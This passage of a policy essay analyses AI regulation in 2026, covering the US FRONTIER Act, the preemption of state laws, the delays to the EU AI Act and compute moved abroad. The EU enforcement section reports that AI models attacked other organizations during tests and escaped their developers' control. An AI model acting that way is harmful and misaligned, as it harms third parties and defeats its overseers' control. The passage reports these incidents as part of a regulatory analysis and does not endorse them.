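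The order could still influence legislators. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) reports that the threat to broadband money led Virginia lawmakers to hold back on AI bills, even though the Commerce Department missed its 90-day deadline to list the state laws it considered onerous. The missing list may even have strengthened the threat, because states could not be sure which laws were safe.

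In Utah, a letter from the White House was enough to stop a state AI bill. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. Companies with widely used chatbots that children might access would also have needed a child protection plan. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On February 12, 2026, the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill then died in the Senate.

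Utah's senators remained legally free to pass HB 286 but chose to go along with a president of their own party. In June, Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, and he told Keith's panel that he would bring the bill back. Many things can decide a single primary, but the result suggests that a Utah Republican would not necessarily have lost his seat by defying the White House on AI.

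Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not with frontier AI. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the act. On May 14, 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, which is based on giving people notice. EPIC said it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably added to the pressure, but they were not the only reason for the change. Polis had signed the original with open reservations, and the legislature had postponed it in 2025, before the executive order.

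A federal threat can thus weaken state laws in the way Cary expected competition between states to, without any company relocating. The threat did not stop states in general from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that states were increasingly doing so despite Trump's warning.

### A federal power to stop a model

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They divided it into smaller bills and on July 23 introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which covers catastrophic risk.

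The Act sets three levels of requirements. Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a report when it deploys such a model and must report critical safety incidents. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, must also publish and follow a risk framework and pay for a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must give continuing access to its records to an independent verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department. This organization judges whether the company's precautions are adequate, while the yearly audit checks whether the company follows its own framework. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million a day.

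The bill also lets the secretary of commerce suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use if the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act includes such a power. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only after a new finding. A company has ten days to contest a provisional order and must receive a ruling within 30 days of doing so, which can leave the secretary only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. Together, the two orders can stop a training run for up to 135 days before the secretary must make a new finding.

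Breaking an order costs up to $10 million a day, or $900 million over 90 days. That is about 5% of Anthropic's revenue in one quarter, so a company that expected to win the market might accept the fine. A court injunction would be harder to ignore, as would the ten years in prison that an executive could face for a willful violation.

The definition of catastrophic risk limits when this power is available. The danger must be present or impending and must come from a single incident, so harm spread over thousands of small events does not count. A verification organization that finds an imminent risk must tell the secretary within 72 hours, but the secretary does not have to act.

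The Act would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This addresses a complaint from the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, that restrictions had relied on older powers of doubtful legality and given companies no due process. It would also leave the decision to one official whom the president can dismiss.

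The American pause in bribery enforcement, which needed no vote in Congress, shows why that matters. The FRONTIER Act partly guards against a similar pause by letting state attorneys general enforce its disclosure and audit duties, although their cases must wait if the federal government sues over the same violations. Only the federal attorney general can enforce an order to stop a model. If a president did not want to use that power, audits would continue, but nobody in the federal government would act on them.

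### Ceiling or floor

The dispute over the Act is mostly about its effect on state law. The June draft would have barred states for three years from any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model", as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this clause could displace all three frontier laws. On June 16, 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove the clause, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

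The July bill is narrower but has no end date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers about transparency on catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect children, regulate the businesses that use AI, and apply general laws that do not target developers. The word "new" could lead to litigation because it might mean either duties that states adopt later or duties that federal law does not already impose. Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at existing laws in California, New York and Illinois.

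In these areas the bill sets a ceiling, so states may not require more than it does. On November 19 Trahan's office published an outline that replaces the ceiling with "floor preemption", under which state laws that protect the public more than the federal law would survive and weaker ones would be preempted. If the federal law required companies to report incidents within seven days, a ceiling would override both New York's 72-hour deadline and California's 15-day deadline. A floor would override only California's, and companies would still have to meet New York's.

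Under a federal ceiling, only Congress can set the standard in the areas the ceiling covers. If Congress sets it too low, or AI changes faster than Congress does, a state that sees the problem cannot act on it. A floor lets each state tighten the rule but not loosen it, which is essentially the remedy Cary proposed for corporate law. It also restores the cost that industry objects to, because companies must track which state is strictest on each point. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is poor evidence of the size of that cost. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group expects, based on its own assumptions, from faster adoption of AI in general.

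There is a case for a single national rule even without those savings. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports the White House's view that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", which is largely right. If California stopped a training run, people in Utah would lose the model without having had a vote, and if California failed to stop a dangerous one, they would share the harm. Even Fiefia thinks the federal government should address catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control over matters such as fraud and children's safety. This is an argument for a federal decision, which the 2025 moratorium did not contain.

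Federal car emissions law offers a middle course between a single national standard and fifty state ones. It let California apply for permission to set stricter limits and let other states choose between California's standard and the federal one, so carmakers faced two sets of rules. The arrangement still depended on the federal government, and in June 2025 Congress and Trump revoked several of California's permissions.

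Under a federal floor, someone also has to decide which law is more protective. Deadlines are easy to rank, but a state law that required faster reports from fewer companies would be stricter in one way and laxer in another, and a court would have to choose. Butler would rather have Congress match the strongest state protections and let courts settle direct conflicts case by case.

The July text may leave states freer to restrain developers than to require disclosure from them. Although it bars states from requiring certification or other approval before a developer trains or releases a model, it does not list a plain prohibition on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047, among the subjects closed to states. The rule that only the commerce secretary may stop a model binds federal officials. A court might well find that such a state ban conflicted with the federal scheme anyway.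 Congress would be wise to specify whether states may impose one, since the power to stop a release matters more than the power to require disclosure.

### The bill in December 2026

In September, Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December floor vote, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, reported that by December 1 Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Besides the regulatory floor, the new version would expand incident reporting and require disclosures and audits for recursive self-improvement, which Amodei also wants federal law to cover. Trahan had published an outline but not the full text.

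The Democratic victory in the November elections makes a floor more likely to pass the House, but the party will have only 56 seats in the next Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump, who has asked for a minimally burdensome standard, could also veto it. None of the three speakers on Keith's panel, from a state legislature, the industry and a privacy group, expected a comprehensive federal law within a year. H.R. 9925 expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after the RAISE Act takes effect.

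## The European Union's AI Act and the duties it postponed

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, more than a year before California enacted SB 53, and applies in stages across 27 countries. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese, so the Union lacks a home government's power over them, but it can set the terms on which they sell to about 450 million Europeans. One part of the Act puts duties on companies that make general-purpose models, and another covers "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit and public services. In July 2026 the Union kept the general-purpose model duties on schedule but postponed the high-risk rules, six days before most of them were due to apply.

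### Duties on models and duties on uses

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* summarizes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and fit into many other products. A company that puts such a model on the European market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Companies have heavier duties for models with "systemic risk." Article 51 presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A company can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission, the Union's executive, can also designate models below the threshold.

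The maker of a model that poses systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) includes loss of control among the risks. These duties still apply if the maker publishes the model's weights. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation rules, but only if they pose no systemic risk.

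The Act's high-risk rules concern what institutions do with AI. If a bank uses an AI system to decide who gets a loan, the system's maker must test it, make it keep records, and design it so that a person can understand its output well enough to overrule it. Before using the system, the bank must assess how it could affect applicants' rights. The bank may still replace its loan officers with the system, but it must appoint someone with the training and authority to overrule it.

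### Reaching a company through its customers

The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company has its headquarters. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes it as applying globally to those who sell AI in the Union. A developer that trains in Texas has the same duties as one that trains in Paris, and can avoid those duties only by giving up its European customers. Like the import ban in the matches treaty, this rule stops foreign firms from undercutting domestic ones in the regulated market.

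The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches until 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a company to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and impose fines. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies to any company with turnover above €500 million. The Commission can also fine a company for giving it incomplete or misleading information, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

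The fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, which favours fast-growing companies. If a company's revenue triples every year, 3% of last year's turnover is only 1% of this year's. A frontier developer that expected a breach to give it a lasting lead could easily afford the fine.

The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from Europe, which would hurt the company more than a fine. If Europe provides a fifth of the company's revenue, the order would cost it nearly seven times the maximum fine in one year. But the developer could still run the model elsewhere and use it to build the next one. The American FRONTIER bill would let an official stop the training itself, whereas the Commission has to rely on the company wanting to keep its European customers.

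### What spread beyond Europe

The Union would have far more influence if companies applied its rules everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect in 2012 and developed the idea in a 2020 book. It resembles the California effect on car emissions, but with a much larger market. Bradford's theory has five conditions. The market must be large, the regulator must be able to enforce its rules, and the rules must be strict. The rules must also target something that cannot move elsewhere, which is true of consumers but not of capital. Finally, companies must find it impractical to make a separate version for the regulated market.

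Siegmann and Anderljung applied the theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the Act was still a proposal. They distinguished a de facto effect, where companies change their products worldwide, from a de jure effect, where other governments copy the law. They expected some of both, and thought the de facto effect was especially likely for high-risk systems from large American technology companies.

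For general-purpose models, the fifth condition holds for some duties and fails for others. Suppose a developer must spend €20 million testing a model and then wait a month before releasing it in Europe. It trains one model for the whole world, so users everywhere benefit from the test. But it can release the model in America and Japan on the first day and refuse European accounts until the month is over. If the model earns €500 million a month outside Europe, waiting everywhere would cost the developer that much, while blocking Europeans would cost almost nothing extra. Developers would therefore probably apply a European duty to train differently worldwide, but delay release only in Europe. Delay is the kind of restraint Amodei wants American law to require.

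The Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025 that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Arab48 names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, complaining of legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. In that chapter, companies promise to continue developing or selling a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, by criteria they set themselves. This promise goes further than a duty to disclose, but the company still makes the most important judgment. OpenAI and Anthropic published safety frameworks in 2023, before the Act was law, so these are poor evidence that the EU changed their conduct.

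Several companies held products back from Europe. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the Union almost three months later. Meta said in 2024 that it would withhold a version of its Llama model that could process images, and Apple delayed AI features on European iPhones. However, Apple blamed the Union's competition law, Meta's dispute with regulators was mainly about using personal data for training, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models had not yet begun. These cases are therefore not evidence that the Act drove products away, but they do show how easily a company can treat Europe separately, which counts against the theory.

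There is little sign that any company changed its conduct elsewhere because of the Act. Some had not even met its requirements in Europe. A year after the duty to summarize training content began, the Commission wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some of them may not have had to publish one yet, because models already on sale before August 2025 have a longer deadline.

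The evidence for a de jure effect is mixed. South Korea's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, resembles the European one in the duties it places on "high-impact" AI. Colorado's 2024 AI Act contained similar duties, but the state replaced the act two months before the Union postponed its own duties. The postponement also means the prediction about American companies' high-risk systems is still untested.

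### Why the Union postponed the high-risk duties

The amending law, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026. The recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give two main reasons for the delay. Technical standards were not ready, and member states had been slow to set up enforcement authorities.

The Act requires in general terms that a high-risk system be accurate and open to human oversight. A standard would turn this into requirements a company can test against, for example by specifying how to measure the error rate of a system that ranks job applicants. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply. Without a standard, a company can still comply, but it has to guess what an inspector will accept.

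This difficulty was real, but the Union had partly caused it. The Act allows the Commission to write common specifications when standards are late, and the Union admitted in the recitals that these specifications and other guidance were late too. When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk were still a draft. National authorities were missing because governments had not set them up.

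Meanwhile, pressure had grown to relax the Act to make Europe more competitive. Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, argued in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024) that Europe had fallen behind the United States largely in digital technology, and that overlapping rules held back its young companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on both the high-risk and the general-purpose rules. The Commission said there would be no pause. That September, Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules.

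A week after his speech, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, still opposed a delay. Bertuzzi's *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters* (2025) reported that she wanted the standards and national authorities ready on time, but that the Commission was already considering a proposal to "stop the clock". The Commission made the proposal in November. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists it among ten packages to simplify existing laws, which followed a call by the Union's leaders. Parliament approved the final text in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*.

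The Union needed to act before August 2026 because standards were late, but that does not explain everything it did. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that under the Commission's proposal, the length of the delay depended on when standards were ready, with December 2027 as the latest date. The final law fixes December 2027 even if the standards arrive earlier. Fixed dates help companies plan and prevent late standards from causing another automatic delay.

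Missing standards are a weaker explanation for other changes in the Omnibus. Companies previously had to ensure that staff sufficiently understood the AI they used. Now they only have to take measures to support that understanding, and the recitals cite the burden on smaller businesses. A separate recital on standards for regulated products begins with the need "to enhance competitiveness and innovation". The most likely explanation is that missing standards made some delay hard to avoid, and the competitiveness argument made legislators willing to relax the rules more than they had to.

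American pressure probably mattered less. Vice President Vance warned a summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, and that August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. But the Union kept the duties that weigh most on American frontier developers, which are those on general-purpose models. The duties it postponed fall largely on European employers, banks and public bodies, and their suppliers. If Washington had dictated the result, the Union would probably have postponed the duties on general-purpose models instead.

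The competitiveness argument is weaker here than it looks, because a foreign company that sells hiring software in Europe must meet the same duties as a European one. European start-ups do have a grievance, since they usually find their first customers at home and so pay for compliance while American start-ups grow without it. European banks that use AI may also fall behind foreign rivals that can adopt it more cheaply. But international competition is no reason to postpone the duties for public services, since a German benefits office, for example, does not compete with foreign offices for claimants.

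### The duties that have to wait

| Duty | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful practices, such as manipulation that exploits vulnerable people | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot or a deepfake | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and public services | August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
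| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* stresses that the Omnibus did not suspend duties that already applied. The Omnibus also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that the ban began on 2 December 2026 and carries fines of up to 7% of turnover. The Union was therefore still willing to impose new restraints on AI companies while it postponed others.

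For some systems, the delay will last well beyond December 2027. If a company lawfully sells one copy of a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design to new customers without meeting the high-risk duties until it significantly changes that design. Companies therefore have a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid improving what they sell. Few AI products stay unchanged for long, which limits the problem, but regulators and companies will probably argue about which changes are significant. For systems used by public authorities, the Act as passed in 2024 set a final deadline of August 2030.

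The postponed duties govern how ordinary institutions replace human judgment. Until they apply, the AI Act doesn't require anyone to be able to overrule a system that rejects job applicants or ranks people for benefits. European data protection law gives some protection against fully automated decisions, but an institution may be able to avoid it by having an employee approve every recommendation without thinking. During the sixteen-month delay, an employer could also dismiss its experienced recruiters, and it may then have nobody competent to overrule the system when the duties apply. People can lose influence in this way without anyone having decided that they should.

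### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. Besides sending letters about training content, the office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent evaluation and how they monitor models already on the market. Chinese companies also received requests, according to Arab48.

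In the harder case, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models attacked other organizations during tests that summer. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews. On 9 October the Commission's scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents and recursive self-improvement (European Commission, *AI scientific panel*).

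On 6 November the office asked both companies more questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which had affected Europe. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) also reports her saying that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A duty to report incidents is not enough in that situation, because a company cannot report what it has not noticed. The office needs people who can examine the models and records directly.

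Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported, before the office's enforcement powers took effect, that only 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The Act may not cover these incidents. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption covers the tests. But Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce risks from the development of models with systemic risk, as KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) points out. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

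If the lawyers are right, the Commission can act only when a company brings a model to market, and by then the model may already have broken into someone else's servers. The broader reading would let the Commission question how a company in San Francisco runs its experiments because the company sells in Europe. That would stretch a law about market access a long way, and it would be hardest to justify for a model the company never intended to sell in Europe.

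Virkkunen accepts that competition is part of the problem. According to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, she said in October that some companies were under pressure and might release products they had not tested enough, and that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. A company in a restraint dilemma would answer that its rivals will sell theirs anyway. The Commission now has the power to stop those rivals within Europe too, but has not yet used that power.

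By early December 2026 the Commission had not fined anyone under the rules for general-purpose models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI that month or in January. A spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Formal cases could anger Trump, who accuses the Union of using its technology laws to target American companies. But because the Commission had received the companies' replies only on 24 November, a delay until January would not show that it had given in to him.

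## Moving computation abroad and releasing open weights

Escaping domestic regulation by moving work abroad is cheaper for an AI developer than it was for a cotton mill owner under the Factory Acts, at least if the developer can get the chips. The mill owner would have had to build another mill and find people to work in it, while the developer can rent a data centre in Malaysia and run it from its existing offices.

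AI companies and their customers can avoid a domestic rule in four main ways. A developer can train its model in a country without the rule. It can run the finished model on servers abroad and sell access to customers at home, if the home law covers only models that run inside the country. Customers can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and run it on their own machines without a supplier. Finally, a company can stay in the country and arrange its work to fall outside the rule. It might train just under a computing threshold, divide its revenue between several firms, or keep its best model for internal research when the law covers only models on sale. The British Parliament closed a gap of this fourth kind in 1867, when it extended the factory laws to small workshops.

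If a company builds a data centre in Abu Dhabi because power is cheap there, that is not leakage, since no rule caused the move. But the data centre gives the company a place to move its computation if its own government adopts a rule later.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

The best evidence that training can move abroad comes from American export controls. These controls are meant to hold China back, so they show how easily computation moves but are little help in estimating how many companies would move it to avoid a safety rule.

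The United States began restricting sales of the most advanced chips to China in 2022. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, also restricted exports to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" with headquarters in China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that the rule did not expressly cover computing power sold as a service. It appeared that Chinese companies could still rent time on chips they could not buy. Demand for the chips fell in China, while Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers. TechSpot reported in 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were moving training offshore, which was legal at the time.

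ServerNews' *Японское неооблако Datasection предоставит китайской Tencent десятки тысяч подсанкционных чипов NVIDIA B200/B300* relays a Financial Times report that the Japanese firm Datasection had reserved most of its first 15,000 advanced Nvidia chips for the Chinese company Tencent under a single three-year contract. Datasection would confirm only that it had a "large customer". It said it could end the contract if American rules changed, and would then have to stop work for perhaps only a week because so many other customers wanted the capacity.

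Nobody has published a reliable total for how much US compute Chinese companies rent through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents (computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips). The upper figure is probably far too high, because ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's whole supply, including rented, domestic, legally imported and smuggled chips, at about 2.8 million (90% range 1.8 to 4.8 million).

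Even the lower figure would matter, because China has few substitutes. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. In *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, Epoch AI guesses that Chinese labs often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones.

Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to expand in the region. Analysts told CNA's *Ctrl-Alt-Pivot?* that the companies were pursuing a growing market more than reacting to geopolitics, and TikTok pledged $8.8 billion for data centres and other digital infrastructure in Thailand. The growing market explains servers that handle Thai payments or videos, which work better near their users. Training can take place anywhere, so the market explains it much less well, and the rented training capacity is more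 likely to be leakage in the strict sense.

### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore company that builds data centres and rents out their computing power, is the best-known case. It has been accused of renting chips to Chinese companies, which appeared to be legal until November 2026, and of shipping restricted chips to China without a licence, which was a crime.

There is good evidence of large purchases and rental contracts. Trade records show that Megaspeed bought more than $4 billion of chips and equipment from Nvidia after March 2023, according to Scripps News' *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show*. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* describes company records that Reuters obtained. They include a $1.52 billion order from Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, for 440 systems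 with advanced Nvidia chips, under an agreement to supply computing power. The records do not identify who used that power or show that any hardware went to China.

The evidence for the smuggling allegation is weaker. NDTV's *Alice Huang's Ties With Gaming Tycoons And Crime Syndicates* reports that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imported $4.6 billion of hardware in the year to December 2025, and that unnamed sources told the Financial Times many of the processors went on to China. Indonesian police also reportedly found empty server racks at a local subsidiary. But Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that Megaspeed's hardware had left his country. Megaspeed says it takes compliance seriously.

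American officials began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 but had disclosed no charges by mid-November 2026, according to Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024*. On 23 November, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which restricts their access to American technology, Lau and colleagues report. Companies can be listed on the basis of official concern, without a conviction. Alibaba disputes Apex's listing and says Apex never diverted chips.

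Some chip smuggling certainly occurs. American prosecutors have charged 17 defendants in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Outlook India's *Megaspeed Was Investigated By US Agencies In 2024*. But charges are allegations, and they cover only smugglers whom investigators find.

### Power, land and capital in the Gulf

In May 2025 the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 are among the partners in its first gigawatt. That November the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each.

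These projects are poor evidence that companies are fleeing regulation. When the governments announced the campus, OpenAI faced no American law restricting the training of frontier models. The Gulf states offered abundant energy, land and money from state funds. But if Congress later restricted training at home, a company that already had a gigawatt of computing capacity in Abu Dhabi could move its work there in weeks instead of waiting years for a new data centre. Projects that companies begin for commercial reasons can therefore increase leakage from later laws.

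### The lag of open-weight models

Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months between January and May 2026. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open-weight model with the highest score on an index of many benchmarks and found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. This method somewhat favors open models. When the researchers required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew to six months.

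The lag may be longer than six months. Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones, and that leading companies do not always release their most capable models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks indicate. In October 2026, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, which is still short. Epoch also reported that month that GLM-5.3, the leading open model in cyber capabilities, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

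Unlike leakage, which is a share of activity, the lag is a length of time, and it limits how long a rule on closed models can keep a capability out of general use. If a state forbids companies to release a dangerous capability for twelve months, and open-weight developers abroad reach it six months after the closed companies did, the second half of the ban protects nobody from people who can download the open model. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days is shorter than a four-month lag, but two 60-day waits in a row would use up the whole lag if open-weight developers kept their pace.

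Slowing the leading American companies might also slow the Chinese developers behind them. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. According to NDTV, Anthropic claimed in September that the Chinese company Moonshot had sent Claude almost 300,000 of its users' requests and presented the answers as Moonshot's work. China called the recent American accusations groundless. If Chinese developers do learn much of what they know from American models, foreign competition would undermine a domestic rule less than the lag between the two countries implies.

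Open-weight models can also stay under a legal threshold without anyone trying to avoid it. According to Epoch's data, training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, little more than half the threshold at which the European Union presumes systemic risk and about 6% of California's threshold. Yet the model scored 148 on Epoch's index, close to GPT-5's 150 and well above the 126 of the original GPT-4, which took over three times as much computation to train. The most likely explanation is better methods and scarce chips. A fixed threshold covers less of the danger each year, even if every company is honest.

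There is little evidence that AI companies deliberately restructure to avoid safety laws. But a company may keep a model internal because it fears misuse or wants to hide its progress from competitors. A law that applies only once a model is sold would still not cover that model.

### How much leakage a state can afford

Leakage can make it pointless for a state to act alone. Suppose, as an invented example, that a state hosts a share *s* = 0.6 of frontier development and would gain *R* = 10 if everyone restrained it. The state's rule costs it *c* = 4 in lost income, and a share *L* of the restricted activity continues abroad. The rule is worthwhile if *R* × *s* × (1 − *L*) exceeds *c*. Without leakage, the gain is 6. It falls to 4 when *L* is one third, and if *L* is any higher, the state does better by not legislating.

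| Leakage *L* | Gain from the rule | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.2 | 4.8 | 0.8 |
| One third | 4 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 3.6 | −0.4 |

The formula assumes that the danger falls in proportion to the activity. If one uncontrolled system anywhere would cause the whole harm, stopping most of the activity may only delay it. The formula also assumes that work is no more dangerous after it moves. If each relocated unit did one and a half times the harm because the new host supervised it less, the rule would stop being worthwhile at a leakage of 22% instead of 33%. And the cost, which the formula holds fixed, probably rises as companies leave and take jobs and tax revenue with them.

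The calculation also omits factors that would strengthen the case for the rule. If a second state that hosts 0.2 of the activity copies the rule, the two states together cover 0.8, and the first state can tolerate leakage of up to one half. A state may also value the time it gains to prepare, even if the restricted work eventually resumes elsewhere.

Nobody has measured *L* for AI. Economists have better data on pollution, because factories report their emissions and governments have priced carbon for two decades. *Would Border Carbon Adjustments Prevent Carbon Leakage and Heavy Industry Competitiveness Losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014) combined 25 studies of climate policies that cover only some countries. Leakage typically ranged from 5% to 25%, with a mean of 14%. A charge on the carbon in imports cut the mean to 6%. All these figures are below the one third in the example, and at 14%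 the state would still gain 5.16 for its cost of 4.

Most of those estimates come from economic models, and studies of what companies actually did have found mixed results. *Searching for Carbon Leaks in Multinational Companies* (Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2022) used emissions that companies reported for 2007 to 2014 and found no evidence that Europe's carbon market had pushed emissions abroad. But carbon was cheap in most of those years, and the EU gave exposed industries many free permits. *Kyoto and Carbon Leakage* (Aichele and Felbermayr, 2015) found that countries with binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol imported about 8% more carbon embodied in goods from countries without them.

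Hanna (2010) found a similar effect for air pollution in *US Environmental Regulation and FDI*. Stricter American rules led the multinationals they covered to increase their foreign output by 9%. This figure is relative to the firms' previous foreign output, while the leakage rate also depends on how much they cut output at home. For example, a firm that makes 80 units at home and 20 abroad would add only 1.8 units abroad.

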